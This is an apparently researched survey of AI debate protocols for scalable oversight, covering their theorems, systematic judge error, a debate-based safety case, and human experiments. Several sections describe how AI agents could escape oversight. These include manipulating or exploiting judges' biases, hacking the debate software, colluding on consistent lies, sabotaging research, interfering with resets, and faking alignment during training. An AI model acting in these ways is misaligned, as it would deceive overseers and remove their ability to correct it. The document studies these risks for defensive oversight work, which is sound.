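The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Let T be the number of steps needed to solve the problem, and l the length of a question to a human. Up to constant factors, the bounds with cross-examination are as follows.

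| Human answers | Honest debater's work | Judge's own work | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| Partly random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

When the answers are fixed, the honest debater always wins. It does only slightly more work than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgements does not increase with the length of the argument. When the answers are partly random, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

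K measures how strongly the conclusion depends on small changes in human judgement. If every answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion holds only if people answer "yes" to all of 1,000 questions. If the probability of each "yes" drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of 1,000 in a row drops from 100% to 37%, so K is more than 600. The method saves human judgements only if K is well below the square root of T.

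Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the random case with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves a study out because she thinks its method is flawed, and she has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

The number of human answers can be large even though it is constant. To measure that share precisely enough, the published protocol uses 192 × d² × log 100 human answers, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. Even for K = 1, this comes to about 20 million. The proof only has to show that the number does not grow with T, and a machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so a practical system might need far fewer answers, though the theorem doesn't show how many.

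The more basic problem is that somebody has to write the whole argument. An AI that writes code would have to document every part of it so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't, in reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Doubly-efficient debate does not work for that kind of knowledge.

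### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps the short debate, which covers only a few parts of an argument, but changes each debater's task. Its main example is a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. Alice, the prover, writes the changes and argues that they work, and Bob, the estimator, reviews them.

In an ordinary debate, Bob has to find a bug. He might claim that a function returns the wrong value, follow Alice's defence down to one call to a software library, and show that the library's version differs from the one she assumed. A human can quickly check the version. But if the code fails in a way that neither debater can locate, Bob loses. Programmers are often better at judging where bugs are likely to be than at finding them, so the new protocol asks Bob only for probabilities:

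1. Alice claims that the pull request works, and Bob estimates the probability that it does.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits her claim into subclaims, for example that the code passes certain tests.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice gains if these imply a different probability for the original claim from the one Bob gave before, and she named the direction correctly. If she got the direction wrong, she loses.
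5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the final round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice's payoff in a round is

rᵏ × a × (v − p),

where p is Bob's earlier estimate and a is 1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To find v, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random, using Bob's new probabilities. If those answers support the claim, v is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The number r is less than 1, and k counts down to 0 in the last round, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.

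Suppose Bob gives a good pull request only a 40% chance of working. Alice calls this too low and proposes three tests, any two of which would be enough to show that the code works. If Bob thinks that the code will pass each test with probability 80%, independently, his figures imply that it passes at least two with probability

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

Alice can expect to gain 0.896 − 0.4 = 0.496, multiplied by the stake for that round. To stay consistent, Bob would have to lower his estimate for each test to about 43%. Alice would then choose a test she knows the code will pass and say his estimate is too low. When a human confirmed the result, she would gain 0.57 at the full stake.

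Now suppose that the code doesn't work and Alice has hidden the reason among ten subclaims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which fits his view that the code fails. Alice can only guess, so she will probably choose a true subclaim, where Bob's figure is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, he will be off by one point. She can win very little unless she finds the flaw herself.

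The general proof shows that there is always a Bob, with computing power not too far above Alice's, whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The construction starts with equal probabilities for every answer and corrects them wherever Alice could exploit an error. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers, so training still has to find such a Bob. His size also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for q = 3 and about a billion for q = 10, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round.

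### Stability

The protocol can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. Bob can attack a true claim by being slightly too pessimistic about each of many subclaims. If Alice's claim depends on all of them, these small errors add up to a large one. An honest Alice therefore needs to split her claim so that small errors about the subclaims cannot overturn it.

The stability condition limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, replacing true answers to the subclaims with wrong ones, each with probability at most ε and in any combination, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument, and the protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

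If all three of Alice's tests are true and any two are enough to support her conclusion, overturning it takes two errors, and ρ is 1.5. If she needs all three, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 3. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, the claim is wrong only if at least a sixth of all the studies are flawed, and ρ is 4. But if 50 of 99 studies support it, a single flawed study reverses the majority, and ρ is 50.

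The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the debate, meaning how many times the debaters can split a claim.

**Completeness.** If an honest Alice can answer all the subclaims and her way of splitting the claim is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.

Soundness means that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff at or below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computing power.

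With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect about 0.0039, while an Alice who is right on 60% of questions gets at most 0.0023 + η. Telling them apart requires η below 0.0016, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². The difference is small, but ordinary debate with a Bob who guesses can do much worse. If Alice splits each claim into q parts and hides one flaw, Bob finds it in only one of every qᵈ debates.

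Soundness doesn't depend on stability. A dishonest Alice who uses an unstable argument still loses on average, but so does an honest Alice who has no stable argument. The protocol cannot distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both.

An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in this theorem. It defined stability by changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and repaired the proof. The July 2026 version contains the correction.

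The repaired result holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. If training leaves Bob too weak to find good replies to Alice's arguments, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Which true arguments would fail?

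Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because one false step can ruin a proof of any length. When a claim needs all of its q subclaims, ρ equals q, and the debate saves no work compared with searching the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer can check proofs, and use the new protocol for everything else.

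Many practical claims have the same form. A contract may be safe to sign only if every clause is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions. A program is secure only if none of its functions lets an attacker in. Tests can make such a claim more stable if several cover each function, so that a mistake about one test matters less. But more tests won't help if none of them covers the one unusual input that causes the failure.

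Close decisions are unstable too, as with the 50 studies out of 99. The best candidates for stable arguments are conclusions in empirical science and law that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. It is still an open question how much of the work that people want to supervise falls into this group.

### Spot checks, with and without an opponent

If an argument is stable, Bob may not need to estimate anything. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), he has two options in each round. He can show that Alice's way of splitting the claim is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or he can pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

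Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. Then she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she cites, his chance of picking a misdescribed paper is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4, which is 1/ρ. In more complicated arguments, some subclaims matter more than others, and Bob can calculate how often to pick each.

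If Alice's opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, his chance of reaching a false claim that a human can check after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of reaching such a claim at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the complete three-round argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level.

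This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw, whether the debaters ask people or predict what people would answer. For a proof of 1,024 steps, halved ten times, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so ρᵈ is 1,024 and the debaters may as well read the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano concluded that random checking has to be able to find the flaws, and this result shows they were close to right for any method of this kind.

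If random checks are enough, the opponent may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They show that a single model can prove its conclusion to a judge if the conclusion would survive errors in a small share ε of the human answers. If the prover has limited computing power, the judge has to ask people 1/ε questions, up to a constant factor, so a conclusion that tolerates 1% wrong answers needs on the order of 100. The method also works, with a single question, if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a kind of function whose wrong values can be corrected using its other values. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can.

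Redundancy can sometimes make a conclusion robust. For human judgements, Chen and colleagues suggest asking a question in several phrasings or to several people, then taking the majority answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) applies a similar idea to Irving and colleagues' pictures of digits. The judge sees many small selections of pixels from one picture, and the computation checks whether most of the verdicts agree on a digit.

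Without that robustness, a lone prover runs into the same difficulty as before. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 200 requirements, a random check finds the conflict 1 time in 200. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 598 random checks if the person may pick the same requirement more than once. Checking each requirement once would be quicker. The paper's protocol also rejects a claim after one failed check. If a true claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each check, because the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake, it passes all 598 only 55% of the time.

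An opponent is most useful for arguments that a single mistake can ruin. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method of this kind can work for every computation, because when one wrong answer can change the result, the judge would have to check every human answer the computation relies on. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent, Bob, does that checking for the judge, but he has to predict human judgement accurately at every step.

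## What if the judge is wrong in places the agents can find?

The theorems about debate show how to reach the answer that human judgements support without collecting them all. As Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat the judgements as defining what is correct. But real judges can be wrong. Suppose people believe that the larger of two medical trials is always more reliable. If the larger trial is badly biased, an agent that defends it may still win every time, however well its opponent explains the bias.

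Training makes this worse. An agent wins more often when it happens to defend the larger trial, so reinforcement learning makes it defend the larger trial more often. In self-play, the same happens to its opponent. Eventually both agents may endorse the larger trial from the start, leaving them nothing to argue about. The judge's systematic error may have affected only a few ordinary questions, but it has become an adversarial error because training rewards both agents for finding whatever persuades the judge.

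Random errors do less harm, because they favour each side about equally and mostly cancel out over many debates.

### Judges who already believe the lie

Irving and colleagues raised this problem in their original proposal. People tend to judge an argument by whether it fits their beliefs instead of whether its logic is valid, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's argument may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not.

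The PSPACE theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the agents' own abilities limit what debate can achieve. Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are above that threshold. They thought that if people are below it, developers could try several things, such as:

- taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges;
- giving more weight to people who judge well, which psychological tests can partly predict;
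- changing the judges' instructions or the time they have;
- training the judges;
- using debate only for questions that people can judge reliably.

The psychological evidence they cited was mixed. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but a third did not. Another found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduce it.

A majority vote helps only if most people don't share the false belief. If most do, a panel is more likely to be wrong than a single judge, just as a majority vote among copies of a policy that usually fails is more likely to be wrong than one copy.

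The agents would also learn to influence the bias. Bob might ask the judge to imagine how the larger trial could have gone wrong, while Alice might remind the judge how often large trials have proved right. Irving and colleagues expected such tactics to help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to do harm otherwise. There is some reason to take the worry seriously. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges who were less confident beforehand gained more from debate.

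Judges may also have to rule on things they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. The agents agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still conclude that the free functor must be unique. But people may not be good at reasoning about unfamiliar terms in general, and an agent might include a step that looks logical but isn't.

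Developers can easily check for one warning sign by asking the judge for its opinion after every statement. If that opinion is still switching between sides at the end, the debate isn't working. A settled opinion is less informative, because a judge with a strong enough bias will also reach one.

### Manipulating the judge

A more extreme worry is that a very capable agent could talk the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they suggested keeping statements short. An agent would then need many statements to manipulate the judge, and its opponent could reply after each one and win by exposing the attempt.

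Early attempts to manipulate the judge might also be easy to notice. For example, an agent that has learned to do this may suddenly start winning whenever it speaks first. Watching for early attempts would not help against an agent that waits to try it until a single success would free it from human control.

Irving and colleagues were uneasy about relying on the opponent. Debate is safer if both agents stay honest throughout training, and also if it can correct an agent that suddenly starts to manipulate. If it is safe only because the agents stay honest, one large lapse could make it fail, and nobody would discover this weakness while the agents behaved well. The same concern applies to an agent that hacks the software running the debate, perhaps so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could expose the hack but would no longer have a reason to.

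Developers might try to reduce the temptation by rewarding both agents when both seem honest. But the judge has no independent test of honesty, so the agents could agree on a set of consistent lies, which competition between them is meant to prevent.

Exposure works best against tricks that the judge can recognise once they are pointed out. If Alice threatens the judge or hides an instruction in a long statement, Bob only has to point to it. Belief bias is harder to expose, because the judge sees nothing wrong with the belief. If Bob says that Alice is exploiting a prejudice about large trials, the judge may think he is complaining because he is losing.

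### Letting a sceptic overrule the judge

The stability condition from prover-estimator debate gives some protection against occasional mistakes by the judge. Suppose the agents can split a claim three times, ρ is 4 at each level, and every human answer at the bottom has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The errors can then change the conclusion with probability at most

4 × 4 × 4 × 0.1% = 6.4%.

Li and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them changes. But a liar can look for subclaims that people always get wrong. The chance of error for those is 100% instead of 0.1%, so the 6.4% limit no longer applies.

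*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a protocol that allows for such errors. Irving, who had by then joined the AI Security Institute, noted that the institute's own work and a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic had both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

He starts with an imaginary computation that goes through every argument and uses a human judgement wherever one is needed. Running it would take far too much work, and debate is a way to get its result with much less. Theorists call the source of these judgements a human oracle, written H. For a question x, H(x) is a probability distribution over answers, since people don't always give the same one.

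If the human answers contain only random errors, the computation can ask again. If people are systematically wrong about something, it has to ask different questions that avoid the mistake. Irving thought this was a lot to expect of it. He preferred to start with a computation that gives safe results when the answers are right, and then change the debate so that it can tolerate a limited share of wrong ones. His assumption about people is

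Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ,

where μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a small number such as 0.001. Nobody knows which questions people get wrong. (If developers know about a particular error, they can deal with it in other ways.)

Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Irving adds two rules:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions with a total probability of at most ε under μ.
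2. Whenever the debate asks people a question from this set, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes.

If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold even if an ε-fraction of the answers were wrong.

To see why this stops false claims, suppose Alice's claim is false but people's mistakes support it. Bob can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and replace their answers with the right ones. The debate then uses only correct answers, so Alice loses. This requires Bob, but not the judge, to find out where people are wrong.

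The drawback is that Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers. Alice's claim is true if most of a certain group of questions have the answer "yes", and people would in fact say "yes" to all of them. If the group has 3,000 questions, at least 2,000 "yes" answers remain after Bob's changes, and she wins. If it has 1,500, Bob can leave her with only 500, and her true claim fails. When a true claim rests on a single answer, Bob can defeat it by overwriting that answer.

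### Which questions count?

Irving called his protocol misleading as it stood because he had not yet said which distribution μ should be. One candidate is the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive. Another is the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters end up asking people. The two can be very different.

Suppose people answer 1,000 of the million questions wrongly, an error rate of 0.1%. If they were asked 20 random questions in a debate, they would answer all 20 correctly about 98% of the time. But the questions in a debate aren't random. An agent that has learned which 1,000 questions people get wrong could steer the debate so that all 20 come from that group, and every answer would be wrong. A low error rate on random questions therefore does little to guarantee correct answers in an ordinary debate.

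Letting Bob overwrite answers helps, but either choice of μ has a problem. If his limit is measured on the natural distribution, he can overwrite the answers to all 1,000 questions and defeat the false claim, but he can also defeat any true claim that depends on them, so the debate would settle very little in that area. If his limit is measured on the induced distribution, he can overwrite only about one query in 1,000, even though people answer nearly all of them wrong, and the false claim wins.

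Developers can always observe the induced distribution by looking at what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Irving stressed that in either case, the claim that people are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions is still an assumption.

### A snapshot of the sceptic

Even if μ is known, Bob cannot write down his set. He would have to say "yes" or "no" for every question that could possibly come up, and the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination:

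1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The developers take a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. They draw questions from μ and ask Cliff whether he would reject the human answer to each. This checks that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When the debate needs a human answer, Cliff is asked whether to reject it, and if he says yes, Bob can set the answer.

Cliff returns to the same state after every question, so he cannot remember what has happened in the debate. If he didn't, Bob could wait for a decisive question and then claim that it was in his set all along. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do and can plan for it.

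The check in step 3 is fairly easy to run because it uses a model's answers instead of people's. In a sample of 100,000 questions, a Cliff that keeps to a limit of 0.1% will reject about 100, while one that rejects 1% will reject about 1,000.

The hard part is that Cliff needs a good strategy before the debate begins. He has to recognise a question that people get wrong without having seen the argument that leads to it. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate goes deeper, but didn't know how. The same question to people can come up in different branches of an argument, so giving each branch its own share of the rejections isn't enough.

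Real agents also have limited computing power, and a limited Bob can only use sets he can describe efficiently. If people's mistakes follow no simple pattern, he may have no way to cover them. Irving suspected that something useful could still be proved in this case, but he wasn't confident.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But for many of the questions debate is meant for, nobody has a correct answer to compare with the human's.

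Irving offered two partial answers. Sometimes people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time. If quick judges disagree with such a team on 2 out of every 1,000 questions drawn from μ, that rate gives some idea of how often the quick judges are wrong. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups make, and as Irving acknowledged, it requires knowing μ, which is hard.

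Irving's other answer was for developers to raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the task they care about, and then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing", but he expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. The resulting ε could be well below the share of questions that people get wrong, in which case the guarantee would not hold.

Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to survive Bob. He compared people to an imaginary oracle that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. Suppose μ gives equal weight to all programs up to some size, and Alice claims that a certain program T stops. Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about T and about every other program relevant to T, because they are a tiny fraction of all its answers. Alice can then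 win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε. But the same difficulty seems to arise with human questions. All possible questions about a particular medical trial make up far less than 0.1% of the questions people are normally asked. So Bob could overwrite all the answers about that trial, and Alice could then hardly defend even an accurate summary of it.

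As Dai noted, the objection assumes that Bob chooses his set after he sees the question, which he does in the snapshot version. If he had to choose first, he could no longer single out one trial, but he could still cover people's real mistakes, since these don't depend on what the debate is about. However, he would need to know about people's mistakes on every subject in advance, and Irving already thought that Cliff had to work out too much beforehand.

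Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected to describing human error with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and how many more depends on the person and the task. Some mistakes are close to random, but others, such as those caused by flattery, go in a predictable direction, and an agent can learn to cause them.

### A safety case that depends on its judges

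A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger it covers is sabotage, for example through false results.

In their scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and does work that would take people one to two weeks. It sends out something like a research paper, then the developers reset the data centre. They trained the agent through debate, and continue to debate its actions and retrain it while it is in use.

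The safety case rests on four claims. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. That share does not grow much while the agent is in use. And errors this rare cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

The second claim requires good judges. Buhl and colleagues expected random errors to average out during training, so they were concerned only with systematic ones. Since people cannot judge every debate, a model would imitate them. The developers would need to show that both people's systematic errors and the model's errors in imitating people stay within some limit.

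To measure how often judges err, developers could hold trial debates on mathematical questions and compare the verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where the answers aren't known, developers could at least look for familiar biases, though they might miss unfamiliar ones. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how low the error rate would have to be.

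The model that imitates people might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with the agents it is judging. Developers could argue that it isn't capable of this, but it is unclear whether that argument would work for a judge model good enough to be useful.

Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They left out questions that involve value judgements because people are probably less biased about technical questions, although people still make reasoning mistakes on those. They also suggested letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, and Irving's protocol is one attempt to work out how to do this. The debate protocol they had in mind, later published in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, does not let debaters block questions.

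### Why only when the stakes are low

The argument limits how many errors the agent makes, but not which ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error the judges miss does as much damage as it can. The agent is still safe if causing a disaster takes more bad actions than it can get away with before the next reset.

Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions in each run, and each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, so a run has five bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions, a run has about a 1 in 3 million chance of reaching that number. If one bad action is enough, the chance is over 99%.

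It is generous to assume that errors are independent across runs when the agent may be trying to cause harm. The agent could make no errors in three runs and 20 in the fourth, and the average would still be five. A limit on the average error rate allows this, so preventing harm depends heavily on retraining quickly enough and on keeping the runs from coordinating. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent coordination, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

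They propose an additional check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained for this purpose would debate the paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. Repeating the debate does not help if the paper contains a mistake that the judge never recognises.

In a high-stakes setting, a single error may be catastrophic, and retraining afterwards would be too late. Developers would need another reason to believe that the agent will behave as well in use as it did in training. It might, for instance, have only pretended to share their aims during training. Buhl and colleagues suggested, among other things, generating many possible actions and debating them before the agent carries one out. They also thought it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes about the most serious errors, so that the remaining mistakes would be harmless. They were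 far from confident in any of this, and did not think anyone could make a strong safety case from their sketch with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from long-established practice in industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to use them to justify systems that already exist. Buhl and colleagues' sketch avoids part of this criticism because it identifies missing evidence for a system that has not been built yet.

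### Mistakes that survive review

A year after the sketch, Buhl and Irving joined other researchers in making a more pessimistic argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. It argues that the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none is trying to deceive anyone.

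The problem arises in tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model shows about a much more capable one. If developers train agents on human judgments of such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

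Suppose, for example, that a batch of papers contains 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 95 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. Of the 85 mistakes they miss, 80 (94%) are subtle. Training on the reviewers' verdicts also discourages obvious mistakes much more strongly than subtle ones, so a larger share of the mistakes in the next batch will be subtle even before anyone reviews it. There may be fewer mistakes overall, but the reviewers will overestimate the improvement because they measure it by the mistakes they can catch.

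AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model can read it. And agents can write papers faster than people can carefully review them.

The difficulty remains when models are the reviewers. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges miss errors in research-level mathematics more often than errors in Olympiad proofs or graduate texts.

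Human scientists have always made errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible substance carried light, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this kind of correction, because releasing a dangerous system may be the experiment that shows an assessment was too optimistic.

### Ten papers with one assumption

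Even if each paper is sound on its own, people can make mistakes when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they may all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

Suppose that each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is

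0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that half of each paper's risk comes from the shared theory, which has a 10% chance of being false. Each paper, taken alone, is still wrong 20% of the time. But the chance that all ten are wrong is now at least 10%, a million times higher.

Besides shared theories, such correlations can come from agents that are copies of the same model or from human reviewers who have the same biases. Comparing papers in pairs won't always reveal the problem, because the uncertainties of a group of papers can be connected even when those of each pair are not.

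Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that when a conclusion draws on many pieces of evidence, Alice should summarise all the evidence and Bob should challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine through a simple operation like addition, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure it would work in general. They thought judges might need to understand how probabilities combine.

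Bowkis and colleagues don't think that existing protocols have solved this. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, and it is easy to see what follows if every step is right. In a safety assessment, though, each part gives a probability, and the overall result depends on how the uncertainties are related. If Bob knows that all ten papers rely on one theory, he can say so, and the judge may be able to check. If neither agent has noticed, the judge sees ten apparently separate reasons for confidence. Even when Bob points out the connection, somebody has to decide how much it matters, and people may misjudge that kind of question.

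Breaking the task down can still be worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but how often they do in safety research is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. Fewer studies would mean fewer correlations to track, but people would have to trust the agent's choice of what to keep.

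Irving is now helping to set up Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its own alignment research. Its founders cite Bowkis and colleagues' concerns and expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch wherever the work depends on a researcher's taste. To find out which methods catch such mistakes, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on problems that experts can judge well but other people can't. Researchers would treat the experts' answers as correct and could measure how much closer a protocol brings the non-experts to those answers.

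## Do people catch more errors when they hear both sides?

In most experiments, people judge better after hearing two opposing experts than after hearing one, especially when the experts can show evidence the judge can trust. These experiments provide less evidence about errors that an agent chose because the judge would miss them.

To test this, researchers need questions with known answers, debaters who know more than the judge, and a baseline to compare debate with. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent.

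### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early success. The 2023 experiment used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long, each question with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, had read the story. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine.

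The judge gave a probability for each answer every round and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25. One who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. Judges therefore did best by stating their real confidence and stopping once another round was unlikely to teach them much.

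Nineteen people, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued and a person judged. In consultancy sessions, the adviser argued for the right answer half the time and had twice the space per round that each debater had.

| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
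| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between human debate and human consultancy about 4% of the time. The human debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.

Michael and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit from debate with GPT-4 mainly to its poor ability to deceive. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. An opponent therefore had few convincing lies to expose. GPT-4 was also poor at exposing them, because it offered less evidence and tended to repeat itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. Better prompting might have improved both its lies and its rebuttals.

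The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, and the participants changed over those months.

Judges failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52% of their mistakes after consultancy, making this the most common reason for those mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Some of these mistakes should be easy to prevent. More skilled honest debaters would miss less evidence, but dishonest debaters would improve too.

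### When debaters become more persuasive

A year later, AI debaters did produce a clear advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and again hid the stories from the judge. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and software checked every quotation against the story. The team trained 30 human judges, kept the best 21 and collected 953 verdicts from them in the final test.

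| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

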